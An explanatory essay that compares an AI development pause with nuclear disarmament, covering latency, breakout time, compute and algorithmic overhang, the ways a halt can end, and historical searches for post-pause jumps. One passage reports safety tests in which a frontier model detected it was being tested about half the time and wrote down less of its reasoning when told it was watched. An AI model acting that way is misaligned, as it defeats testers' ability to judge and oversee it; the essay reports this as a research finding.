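# AI pauses and nuclear rearmament: where the comparison breaks down

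## What nuclear rearmament and an AI pause have in common

Nuclear disarmament and a pause in AI development are both attempts to hold a technology below a level that people could otherwise reach. A state that dismantles its nuclear weapons still has the physicists, reactors and records to build new ones, and a company that stops training more capable AI systems still has the computers and staff to start again. Critics of each policy point to this remaining capacity. Critics of disarmament say that former nuclear powers could rearm quickly, and that fear of rearmament would make a disarmed world unstable. Critics of an AI pause say that computer chips and better methods would accumulate during the pause and produce a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

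### The capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, given its materials, plants and skills. It comes in degrees. In 1976, two years after India had exploded a nuclear device, the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling asked whether India "had the bomb". He thought that people who asked this cared whether India had the people and equipment to produce a weapon if it decided to, and not much about whether a finished one was in storage. Switzerland, he added, does not really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, proposed describing latency as a schedule of how many weapons, of what explosive yield, a government could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons. India, having already built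 some, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

Latency is much more common than possession. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 10 states that have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that have had latent capacity. Sverre Lodgaard, in a note on a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, gives a finer breakdown for 1939 to 2012. Thirteen countries got only as far as partial latency, meaning they could make a few grams of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium used in bombs) in a laboratory. Ten more reached full latency, meaning they could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten built nuclear weapons. Of those last ten, only South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and it has not built another.

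Rebuilding a nuclear arsenal after giving it up is called reconstitution. South Africa is the only candidate, and it has not rebuilt its arsenal, so most of what strategists have written about reconstitution is hypothetical. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, distinguishes two ways of having the option. A government may deliberately keep factories and weapon designers ready as a hedge, or it may simply have a large civilian nuclear industry that it could turn to weapons.

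How quickly disarmed states could rearm depends on how much they keep. Ford describes a scheme of the 1990s in which states would take their weapons apart but keep the warheads, missiles and fissile material, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Two analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, imagined the major powers keeping enough industry to rebuild hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months. In a 1984 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, a reader suggested that disarmed states could still rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, a British scientist and former government adviser, replied that no country that had really got rid of all its weapons could do it so fast.

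Breakout is a secret or open dash from a permitted position to a forbidden weapon, and breakout time is how long the dash would take. A state can break out without ever having owned a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from its first one. In the disarmed world that Ford discusses, one state commits the offence by breaking out, and the others respond with reconstitution.

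Strategists disagree about whether the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would help keep a disarmed world at peace. Jonathan Schell, a writer and disarmament advocate, hoped in *The Abolition* (1984) that if every major power could rebuild, each would be deterred from cheating because it could expect its rivals to rearm too. Schelling feared that the same ability would set off a race to rebuild whenever war looked likely, and that the winner would be strongly tempted to strike first. The debate continues in Fuhrmann's *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), which revisits his earlier claim that states can get some of the benefits of deterrence without building weapons.

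### Pauses and overhang

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, often measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A training run is the long calculation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well on a large body of data. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, but methods improve as well. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. If researchers find a method that reaches the same level with half the operations, they in effect double the size of every existing data centre.

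A pause is an enforced halt to the development of AI systems more capable than those that already exist or that the rules permit. Proposals differ over where to set the limit and when to lift it. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants nobody to train systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The leading companies passed GPT-4, a 2023 model, long ago. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, proposes a limit modeled on the Iran deal. It would permit a system only if a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to build a gravely dangerous one.

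What might happen after a pause is easiest to see in a thought experiment by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger. Suppose that tomorrow a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities, everywhere in the world, for five years, and that the ban then ends completely. Heninger leaves aside how anyone would enforce it. During the five years chip makers go on improving their hardware. When the ban ends, developers can train new systems with far more compute than anyone could have used at the start, and capability grows extremely fast, or leaps, until it is back on its old trend. Such an outcome might be worse for safety than steady growth over the same period. Safety researchers would have had less time to work with the most advanced models, and the public less time to get used to each level of capability before the next arrived. (Heninger states the worry in order to test it, and the history of other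 technologies left him doubtful.)

What builds up during a pause is usually called overhang, and it has two parts. Hardware overhang is computing power that exists during a pause but that the rules keep out of larger training runs. Algorithmic overhang consists of better training methods that researchers find during a pause but have not yet applied at full scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the compute available for the largest possible run doubled in each of the five years of Heninger's ban. It would grow by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If better methods also halved the compute needed for a given result each year, they would add another factor of 32. The two factors multiply, so the first run after the ban could be equivalent to one 32 × 32 = 1,024 times as large as the last run before it. *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) suggests measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude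 (factors of ten), and this one would be about three.

Whether developers could turn such a multiple into capability straight away is a separate question. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two simple models. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers who have stopped for a while return to it when they resume. This is catch-up, meaning that capability grows faster after a halt than before it and moves back towards the level people would have expected without the halt. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, and a pause of length *t* delays everything by *t*. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two and does not claim to know where. It also points out that developers cannot catch up while a limit on training is stable and nobody can get round it, however much they could do without the limit.

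### The shared form

The two arguments have the same structure. A halt reduces or limits what exists, but resuming may still take little time. A treaty could bring the number of warheads in the world to zero while hardly changing the time a state would need to build more. Advocates of abolition do not deny this. Schell, in *The Power of Abolition* (2009), accepted that nobody can ever entirely erase nations' latent nuclear capacity. In the AI case, the corresponding quantities are the capability of the best permitted system and the time a developer would need to go beyond it.

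"The way back" means something slightly different in each case, though. A state that rearms returns to a kind of weapon that people have built and exploded many times, while a developer that catches up after a pause returns to a trend line where the systems may be ones nobody has made before. This makes breakout time for AI much more of a guess. *AI breakout time* proposes an estimated two to three years largely because the estimate could be badly wrong, and the real aim is a margin of at least one year.

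Hardware overhang also looks more like the incidental latency of a state with a civilian nuclear industry than like deliberate latency. In Heninger's story, people have chips because they want to use them, for instance to run the AI systems that the ban allows, rather than to prepare for the end of the ban. Much of the same equipment could also be used for training.

People who think the comparison breaks down usually point to three things that would continue during an AI pause. Factories would keep making chips, adding to the stock of computing power, whereas a disarmament treaty would presumably shut the plants that make weapons material, or at least put inspectors in them. Research on methods would also continue, and could let developers do more with each chip. And knowledge would keep spreading through publications, leaks and open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone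 can download and run), so more people might be able to break out at the end of a pause than at the beginning.

All three depend on the design of the pause. The plan in *AI breakout time* would limit how many chips any one organisation may hold and would forbid research on algorithmic efficiency, though it expects some of that research to continue illicitly and to leak. Capacity can grow on the nuclear side too. According to a 2026 commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS), arms control worked by managing deployment and never paused research in physics. Ford cites a count of at least three dozen countries that were technically capable of building nuclear weapons by 1997, and says the number has grown since. Any real difference must be in how fast capacity grows and how much each addition shortens the time needed to rearm or to break out of an AI pause.

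### Four ways a halt can end

Who makes the jump and how much warning everyone else has depend on how the halt ends. It could end in at least four ways: secret violation, open withdrawal, collapse in a crisis or planned lifting.

In a secret violation, one party breaks the rules while the others keep them. Schelling thought this would be easy for a nuclear state, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer and only the fear of a whistle-blower could make success at all uncertain. An AI developer would have to hide a training run, and how hard that is depends on the size of the run it needs. AI Impacts judges it much easier to monitor every run above 10²⁶ operations than every run above 10²⁰, and expects monitoring at any fixed threshold to get harder as the world's total compute grows. The overhang that matters here is only what the violator can gather unnoticed, which may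 be a small part of the total.

A country that withdraws openly gives the others notice, but it chooses the date. Schelling wondered whether a political party could campaign to abandon a treaty on zero nuclear weapons, and what other nations would do if it did. Schell wrote that if Russia broke an abolition agreement, the United States could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms itself. AI Impacts lists several ways a country's limit on training runs might end. The government might change its mind about the risks, or become alarmed by a rival's progress, as Americans did when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. A court might also strike the limit down, which would take the country out of the pause without its government choosing to leave.

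If an agreement collapses in a crisis, all parties are freed from it at nearly the same time, at a moment nobody planned. Schelling worried most about this case. As a major war approaches, each government has to assume that the others will start rebuilding nuclear weapons, so they all do. An AI pause could fail the same way if rivals came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the others had already stopped observing it.

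Under planned lifting, the rules end on a known date or once an agreed condition is met, and all developers may start again together. Heninger's five-year ban is the clearest example. PauseAI's proposal ends on a condition, and the AI Futures Project's delay lasts a year. The end can also be gradual. AI Impacts prefers a slowly rising ceiling, or safety audits for training runs, to a ceiling that disappears all at once. Advocates of a pause can be vague about how it would end. According to the NUS commentary on a report by the AI company Anthropic, the report gives no criteria for resuming, and a pause without them only defers the problem.

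The nuclear literature is mostly about halts that end through secret violation, open withdrawal or collapse, while the overhang argument is mostly about a pause that is lifted as planned. They differ because hardly anyone proposes to abolish nuclear weapons only until a certain year. Schell, for example, wanted abolition to finish with a formal ban that made mere possession a crime against humanity. Comparing a jump after an AI pause with nuclear breakout therefore often means comparing different events. When a pause is lifted as planned, every developer in the world moves at once, in the open, at a time that governments have known about for years. Nuclear breakout leaves a single state with a few weapons while its rivals have none. If breakout seems more frightening, that may be due as much to the way the halt ended as to any difference between AI and the bomb.

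A fairer comparison would match a hidden training run with a hidden warhead, and an AI pause that collapses just before a war with a disarmament treaty that does the same. The planned lifting of a pause is harder to match. The closest parallel in the nuclear literature may be Schelling's tentative suggestion that governments in a crisis might agree to rearm together, each up to a minimum deterrent, under the inspection procedures they had set up for disarmament.

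## The view that a pause stores up a jump worse than nuclear breakout

Some opponents of an AI pause think the jump in AI capabilities when it ended would leave the world worse off than no pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), when campaigners were asking for a halt at the level of GPT-4. Matthew Barnett, writing in the same online debate, largely assumed the jump would happen and asked whether any government would dare to end a pause if a jump would follow.

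The argument rests on five claims. A pause forbids developers to use their growing capacity for larger training runs, but it does not stop the capacity from growing. The longer the pause lasts, the more unused capacity they have. When the pause ends, they use all of it at once. Safety researchers have had no stronger models to study during the pause. Society then has to absorb several years of change at once.

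### Capacity that grows while nobody may use it

Most technologies would not build up much overhang during a pause. If engineers stop working on a new kind of engine, usually nothing accumulates that would make the engine better when they return. A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested that AI is different because its bottleneck may be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI. Belrose points out that the best-known pause proposals of 2023 did not cover hardware research, and she thinks politicians would find that research hard to stop because the same chips are used in consumer electronics and scientific work. At the rate of improvement she assumes, AI hardware would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years.

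Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, considers plateaus caused by a shortage of money or ideas rather than by law. He expects energy supply and trained people to build up along with cheap computing power, because these trends run across many industries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists several ways a pause could go wrong. In one, hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that lifting the pause leads to "explosive advances" riskier than steady progress would have been. In a more extreme version, the pause holds until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models. The jump could then happen without anyone lifting the pause, and governments could do little about it.

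Belrose fears the jump because it might start a fast takeoff, in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power. She thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong aims comes from such sudden leaps. But her essay also contains two reasons to expect a smaller jump. First, better hardware would improve existing models even during the pause, since a model with more computing power can produce many ideas, compare them and check its own work. Some of the rise would therefore come during the pause, while people could watch it happen. Second, a model's capability follows a power law in the compute used to train it, so each further increase adds less capability. She uses this to argue that progress would be gradual without a pause, but it would also apply to the first training run after one. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings,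 and developers would get the gains from all four at once, which may be much less than a sixteenfold improvement.

### What safety researchers and the public would miss

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Belrose describes it as a process of trial and error in which researchers watch a model misbehave, try a correction and look at the result. A pause at GPT-4 would confine them to models that, in her view, they could already align fairly well. As evidence, she cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on. It produced mostly theory and philosophical argument, much of which she considers useless or misleading for later systems. She argues that the jump after a pause would also make alignment harder. When progress comes in small steps, developers can use well-tested models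 of one generation to help align the next, but after a large step the new model may be smarter than its overseers and all their trusted models combined.

Bostrom builds a similar idea into a mathematical model of when to launch superintelligence. In the model, safety work progresses at a moderate pace until the first system capable of superintelligence exists. Researchers can then study the actual system, and for some weeks or months they make very rapid progress, which he calls a "safety windfall". Fast progress continues for about another year before the easy problems run out. Under many of the settings he tries, the best policy is to reach a capable system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. A pause well before then would add less safety per year. However, Bostrom assumes the windfall and uses the model to work out what follows from it. The model also fits a developer who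 can stop with a finished system in hand better than one who comes out of a long ban with a sudden abundance of chips and competitors in the same position.

The claim about safety research has weakened since 2023, because a pause that began now would stop at a much higher level. Researchers still have much to learn from existing models. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, and the testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. Studying these problems alone would take years, and a pause would allow it. Access to the strongest models doesn't settle everything either. An interview summary by Tom Reed points out that experiments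 on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence "from below", a limit that applies with or without a pause. A pause would mainly deprive researchers of the series of models in between, where a problem might have shown up while it was still small.

The public would lose time to get used to each level of AI before the next. Leicht thinks a plateau could make matters worse, because politicians relax when nothing alarming happens and stop believing the people who warned them. A legal pause is a little different, since the rules would still be there, but governments might well neglect to plan for its end. However, the interview that Reed summarises describes a large "product overhang", meaning that people could spend years learning to use existing systems better even if all new training stopped. Those years would presumably leave schools, courts and employers better prepared for the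 next system, though they would still have no experience of anything stronger.

### Returning to a known level, or passing it

The strongest point in this view's favour is that nuclear rearmament would return the world to a situation it already knows, while the jump after an AI pause might not. Physicists can calculate the effects of nuclear weapons, and governments have seen them. The world has lived with tens of thousands of warheads at once, and a state that broke out of an abolition treaty would start with a handful. Officials could look up how their predecessors managed the danger with hotlines, inspections and arms control treaties. There may be no such record to consult after an AI pause. People would have experience only of models from before the pause, and the first large training run afterwards could exceed the best of those by several years' worth of progress. Nobody would know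 in advance what the new system could do, or which precautions had stopped working.

That is a real difference between the technologies, but it makes nuclear rearmament look less dangerous than it would be. Although the weapons would be familiar, no government has ever faced the race to rebuild them that Schelling feared. During most of the Cold War, each superpower had forces that could survive a first strike, which is nothing like a world in which one state has five warheads and the others have none. The nearest precedent is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, but even then no other state was racing to reassemble weapons it had recently taken apart.

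AI systems would be new even without a pause, because steady progress takes the world past every previous level each year. A pause that ends badly makes the step larger and gives people less time at each level. Someone who fears untested systems as such has a reason to want a longer pause, since it delays them, while someone who fears large steps should care mostly about how the pause ends.

### Lifting a pause in stages

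If governments raise the limit on training gradually, developers can't use their whole stock of chips and methods at once. After each increase, researchers can study a somewhat stronger model and the public gets some time with it, which also answers much of what the critics say about safety research and society. It doesn't answer their claims that capacity grows during a pause and that a longer pause stores up more. To do that, a pause would have to cover the chips themselves. A group of researchers proposed such a scheme in October 2026, and some of its members describe it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training and governments would phase out the old ones, although better methods could still accumulate.

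Belrose replies that lifting a pause in stages would help only in part, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Suppose a pause lasts *P* years, available compute doubles at a steady rate throughout, and the limit then rises smoothly for *N* years until it catches up with what is available. The limit has to cover *P* + *N* years of growth in *N* years, so permitted compute doubles (*P* + *N*)/*N* times as often as it would have without a pause. After a ten-year pause, permitted compute would grow at twice the usual pace if the limit were lifted over ten years, three times the usual pace over five years, and eleven times over one year. Belrose is therefore right that the effect does not vanish, but growth at twice the usual pace is much more gradual than ten years' growth in an afternoon. Governments could also let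 the limit rise at the old pace and never catch up, but that would leave a permanent reserve of forbidden capacity, which could still come into use if someone cheated or the agreement collapsed.

She also doubts that anyone would get a carefully planned schedule. The date would become a party-political issue, and pressure to drop the limits quickly would grow as countries outside the pause drew closer. This is the better of her two replies, since it needs only ordinary political behaviour, but it assumes that some important countries never joined the pause. Someone would then have kept building stronger models, and developers leaving the pause would at first be catching up with foreign rivals rather than passing every level the world had known, which was the most frightening part of the contrast with the bomb.

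Some proposals from 2026 avoid a complete stop. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, with auditors checking how they use it. In its example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 per cent, moves most of the difference to serving customers, and raises other research, including safety work, from 4 to 11 per cent. New models would still arrive, but more slowly. This does not eliminate the overhang, because the chips that serve customers could go back to research. If the cap were suddenly lifted, the example company could immediately increase its capabilities research to slightly more than triple the capped level,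 and further if it had bought more chips in the meantime.

### A sudden end or no end

Barnett's essay is about the opposite fear, that the pause never ends. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA in 1974 did, but others lead to lasting restrictions. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident of 2011 became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power plants. Barnett thought an AI pause would probably last too, because he saw no way to prove in a strict sense that a new system was safe, so the condition for resuming would never clearly be met.

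Governments can see that lifting the pause might release a jump, so they hesitate and extend it. Each extension adds to the overhang and gives them more reason to hesitate next time. Barnett thought they might keep extending the pause, or else lift it only very slowly. He counted an indefinite pause as a great loss because the world would forgo the wealth and medicine that AI could bring. He also thought that as training got cheaper, governments could probably enforce the ban only through something like a global police state.

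Bostrom lists the same worry separately and explains it with an everyday example. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water stands at the edge and thinks "not today", and can think the same thing every day.

An endless pause and a sudden jump are alternatives, so a critic should not count both in full against a pause. If the pause never ends, nobody trains on the stored capacity and there is no jump. If it ends in a jump, advanced AI arrives, and the harm from delay is limited to the years of the pause. A critic can fairly weight each outcome by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden jump would do 100 units of harm, an endless pause 60 and a slow lifting 10, and that their chances are 30, 40 and 30 per cent. The expected harm is 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 57. Adding the harms of the two worst outcomes gives 160, but those outcomes cannot both happen.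 Barnett's own mechanism also changes the chances, because governments that fear a jump enough to delay the end of a pause are less likely to end it abruptly.

In a mixed case, governments might extend a pause for decades and then lose control of it as training became too cheap to police. The world would have waited decades for AI's benefits, though not lost them for good, and would then face an especially large jump.

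The two outcomes also tend to come from different political conditions. In Belrose's account, competition with countries that never paused causes the hasty lifting. Bostrom thinks that competition among several actors would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries more about such delay where a single dominant power or an international body controls the timing. Belrose calls her opposition to a pause "disjunctive": she doubts that anyone can establish a worldwide pause, and would oppose one that did work because enforcing it might lead to permanent tyranny. The most dangerous jump would require elements of both conditions. The agreement would have to be so tight that nobody anywhere had built a stronger model, and then break down too quickly for anyone to lift the limits in stages. An AI pause that collapsed in an international crisis would fit that description, and it is also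 the case closest to the rearmament race that Schelling feared.

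## The view that the jump would be smaller or safer than breakout

Chips and methods accumulated during a pause matter only if developers can turn them into capability much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. Several researchers who take the dangers of AI seriously doubt that developers could do this. They expect a pause to delay dangerous systems and the rebound afterwards to be partial or slow, which would make the end of a pause less alarming than a state's rush to build a nuclear weapon.

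### Two models of a two-year halt

Zach Stein-Perlman's 2023 AI Impacts essay on overhang presents two models, catch-up and simple delay. The difference between them is easy to see in the case of a two-year halt.

In a simple example, capability starts at zero and would rise by one unit a year without a halt, but development stops for two years. In both models, capability is still at zero when the halt ends, when it would otherwise have reached two. If developers then return to the old trend, capability jumps from zero to two almost at once and follows that trend from then on. Five years after the halt began, it stands at five, as it would have without the halt. If developers merely resume, capability rises from zero at one unit a year, stays two years behind the old trend, and stands at three five years after the halt began.

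Stein-Perlman's graph also includes a curve between these two, on which developers recover a share *c* of the lost progress. Once they have recovered it, capability in year *t* is *t* − 2(1 − *c*). If *c* is a quarter, the jump is worth six months of progress and a permanent delay of eighteen months remains. The bigger the jump, the shorter the permanent delay. So critics who say that developers would soon make up all the lost time are predicting a large jump, while those who say that AI's benefits would arrive years late forever are predicting a small one.

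The same question matters to a single company. Suppose a company leads its rivals by a year and stops alone for a year. It gets its lead back if it can return to the trend line it was on before, but if it can only resume from where it stopped, it will be level with its rivals.

To find out which model is closer to the truth, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, capability depends mostly on compute, and developers who suddenly had much more of it could leap ahead. A large difference would mean that they also need other things that take time to develop. He also asks whether a leading company could go straight to a training run of 10²⁸ operations without wasting most of the compute. He does not claim to know either answer, but he gives several reasons to expect less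 than full catch-up.

The simplest reason is that companies learn from experience, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Researchers also could not find every better method during a pause, because some can be discovered only at large scale or are useful only there. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for larger runs, and the promise of still better ones attracts investors and talented staff. Users' conversations with new models provide training data, and the models speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this. Frightening new capabilities can slow progress by turning the public or governments against AI, but Stein-Perlman thinks that on balance progress leads to more progress.

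How much a pause interrupts depends on what it allows. A company that may go on selling its existing models keeps its customers and much of its income, and it can still use those models to help with research. Lost experience with large training runs is harder to replace, but it probably slows the rebound more than it shrinks it. Suppose that after a five-year ban, developers could train runs a thousand times larger than before. If they are willing to increase the size only tenfold at a time, they need three steps. If each step takes six months to plan, train and test (an invented figure), they catch up on five years of growth in eighteen months. That is more than three times the old pace, but it gives people time to notice a problem after the first step.

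Nuclear rearmament fits the model of full return better than AI does. A state that rebuilds a bomb from a tested design gets a weapon about as powerful as the one it dismantled, and it does not need to learn anything new from a smaller bomb first. Losing skilled people would delay the weapon rather than weaken it.

### Delay and rebound

Even if a pause ends in a fairly quick rebound, it has still delayed everything by the length of the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, treats this delay as the direct effect of a pause and the faster growth afterwards as an indirect one. An indirect effect can outweigh a direct one, but the essay puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that it does.

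The essay also separates the claim that overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks, which may well be true, from the claim that overhang makes a pause worse than no pause. People often confuse the two. The second claim holds only if most progress in alignment has to come from studying models close to superhuman level, and the rebound is so fast that researchers reach each level of capability having learned less than they would have without a pause.

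The essay illustrates this with two worlds. In the first, developers gain one unit of capability in each of ten periods. In the second, they gain nothing for nine periods and then ten units in the last. The first world looks safer because researchers spend more time with strong models, but only if three assumptions hold. The danger has to begin near ten units, not at two or seven. Developers in the second world have to gain all ten units in the last period rather than, say, four. What researchers learn from harmless models has to carry over to dangerous ones.

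The time lost then depends on how fast developers would use up the overhang, compared with how fast AI would have made the same progress without a pause. People who think most alignment work will happen near the end usually expect that last stretch to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. For them to lose much time, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The essay considers this unlikely, because a pause slows research, work on supporting software and the gathering of skilled people in one place, and many of the steps must happen in sequence.

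A hypothetical example shows what the critic has to prove. In it, a three-year pause cuts the time researchers have with nearly dangerous models from two years to six months. They lose eighteen months of the most useful time and gain three years with existing models, so the pause hurts safety research only if a year with nearly dangerous models is worth more than two years of the pause. If the rebound leaves them eighteen months with nearly dangerous models, they lose only six months, and a year with those models would have to be worth more than six years of the pause. Bostrom's assumption of a "safety windfall" once the real system exists could justify a high ratio, but someone would have to argue for it.

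A rule about the burden of proof is not evidence of how fast the rebound would be. The essay's evidence on that was the 2023 shortage of AI chips, which the author took as a sign that a pause would not remove every bottleneck. One reader drew the opposite conclusion, that a pause would relieve the shortage by letting chips accumulate. The author replied that manufacturers who expand cautiously in a boom would expand even more cautiously after losing their largest customers. The shortage is consistent with both arguments, so it is weak evidence for either.

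### Heninger's search for a precedent

If pauses usually cause jumps, the history of technology should contain examples. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, looks for them among technologies that depend heavily on one input, as AI depends on chips and vehicles depend on engines. Heninger wanted cases where something external, such as a law or a war, had stopped progress while the input kept improving. Overhang would appear on a graph as a clear trend, a flat stretch, and then a burst of growth back to the trend.

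He used two collections, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Most of the database's 135 entries record a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. The investigation has 21 case studies of technologies ranging from bridges to chess programs. In total he looked at several hundred graphs. He also thought of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

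The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the war drew industry to more important work. John Cobb drove at 394 miles an hour in 1947, and his record stood until 1963, when Craig Breedlove took it in a jet-powered car. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. AI Impacts calculates that the rate of progress rose from 1.8 miles an hour per year to 164 for the two years after Breedlove's record. The record still did not quite return to its prewar trend, and another pause soon followed.

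Heninger adds that land speed records have little economic or military value. Had they mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the records would have risen more smoothly. The case is therefore a poor guide to AI, but the differences don't help his side. AI developers would prepare for the end of a pause with far more money and attention than anyone gave to fast cars, and the law would keep them from starting early.

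Two other graphs show a slowdown followed by a jump, but the slowdowns came from technical difficulties inside the field, not from anyone holding back better technology. Progress in optical cables stalled because moving from the third generation to the fourth required three changes at once, where most earlier transitions had needed one. It then caught up. Particle accelerators improved slowly as one design ran out of improvements, and quickly when a new design replaced it.

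Actual bans provide less evidence. Alcohol was illegal in the United States from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general improved and other countries went on brewing and distilling. Heninger could find no comparable data on production costs before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which he takes as a sign that costs did not suddenly collapse, but many other things affect how much people drink. In 1974, the National Academy of Sciences called a halt to work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year, the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines and prohibited some experiments. Scientists have since relaxed some of the rules, but the field is still more tightly regulated than before the halt. The ban has ended only partly, so this case doesn't show how fast a field would move if a ban ended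 completely.

Heninger uses nuclear power to test what people expect when restrictions are loosened. The cost of building American reactors fell in the 1960s, then rose steeply as safety regulation increased. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the falling trend of 1963 to 1966 to the present and predict reactors a million times cheaper, but nobody predicts this. Heninger concedes that the trend would probably not have lasted that long anyway, and a reader pointed out that the cost of materials alone rules out such a fall. The same reader expected some catch-up if the rules changed, slow at first while the industry rebuilt its workforce and then faster. Extending a three-year trend over six decades is easy to argue against, and Heninger's argument does not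 refute the reader's milder version of overhang.

The failed search shows that bursts of growth after a pause are rare in the record, but the record also contains very few pauses of the relevant kind. Heninger needed cases with an external halt, an input that kept improving during it, and a complete end to the halt. Among several hundred graphs, he found one that roughly qualified. The lack of overhang in hundreds of technologies that nobody paused is not evidence about what happens after a pause. Stein-Perlman had already doubted that any really good historical parallel existed.

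The 21 case studies have a useful bias, because AI Impacts chose them for looking likely to contain sudden jumps. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons were among the biggest jumps, with roughly 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Heninger observes that accelerating growth is more likely than a pause to precede a jump. The bomb's original arrival was a much greater leap than any he could link to stored capacity, and it is fair to worry that AI could make a similar leap without a pause.

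### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger's explanations are more speculative, as he acknowledges. He first argues that temporary bans tend to stay for political reasons. The coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it has less money and influence than before. Republicans campaigned for years against Barack Obama's health care law and could not repeal it even when they controlled the government. Heninger also cites a preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that American states had adopted in close referendums. About 40 per cent were still in force a century later, but most of the others had gone within a few decades, so the study is weak evidence that a ban would last.

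This explanation also doesn't show that a jump would be smaller or safer. It makes a jump less likely by making the end of a pause less likely, which leads back to Barnett's fear of a pause that never ends. If governments did lift the ban completely, the persistence of other bans would not slow developers down.

His next explanation is that new technologies depend partly on hype, which attracts venture capital and talent. Under a ban, investors worry that the technology may never be profitable and move their money elsewhere. They might return quickly when the ban ends, but the talent would not, because students would have chosen other subjects and experienced researchers would have changed careers. Critics of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replied that a pause would put many people off the field only if it lasted five years or more and everyone expected it to continue. That seems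 right for a pause with a known end date, but it is less clear for an open-ended one, because students couldn't tell whether the jobs would exist.

A five-year pause with a published end date might have the opposite effect. Investors could wait for the date, and companies could keep their best people planning the first large training run. Heninger's mechanism is strongest when nobody knows when the pause will end, but he states the worry using a fixed five-year ban, where the mechanism is weakest.

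He also doubts that an input keeps improving at the same rate once a major customer stops buying it. Fast cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

### Compute as a tighter limit

If compute is AI's bottleneck, as the reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested, the technologies in Heninger's graphs may be a poor guide to what would happen after an AI pause. Another reader cited the history of machine learning, in which better hardware has often let researchers quickly beat old records by running algorithms that had needed too much compute.

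The best-known example may be AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. A small team trained it on graphics chips that manufacturers had developed largely for video games, so something like a hardware overhang existed. AI Impacts included AlexNet among its 21 cases and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the error rate. That isn't very reassuring, because the comparison rests on only two earlier years of contest results, and a leap worth five years, which is what people fear after a five-year ban, would not have counted as a jump. The ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, a longer series, also show no jump of more than ten years.

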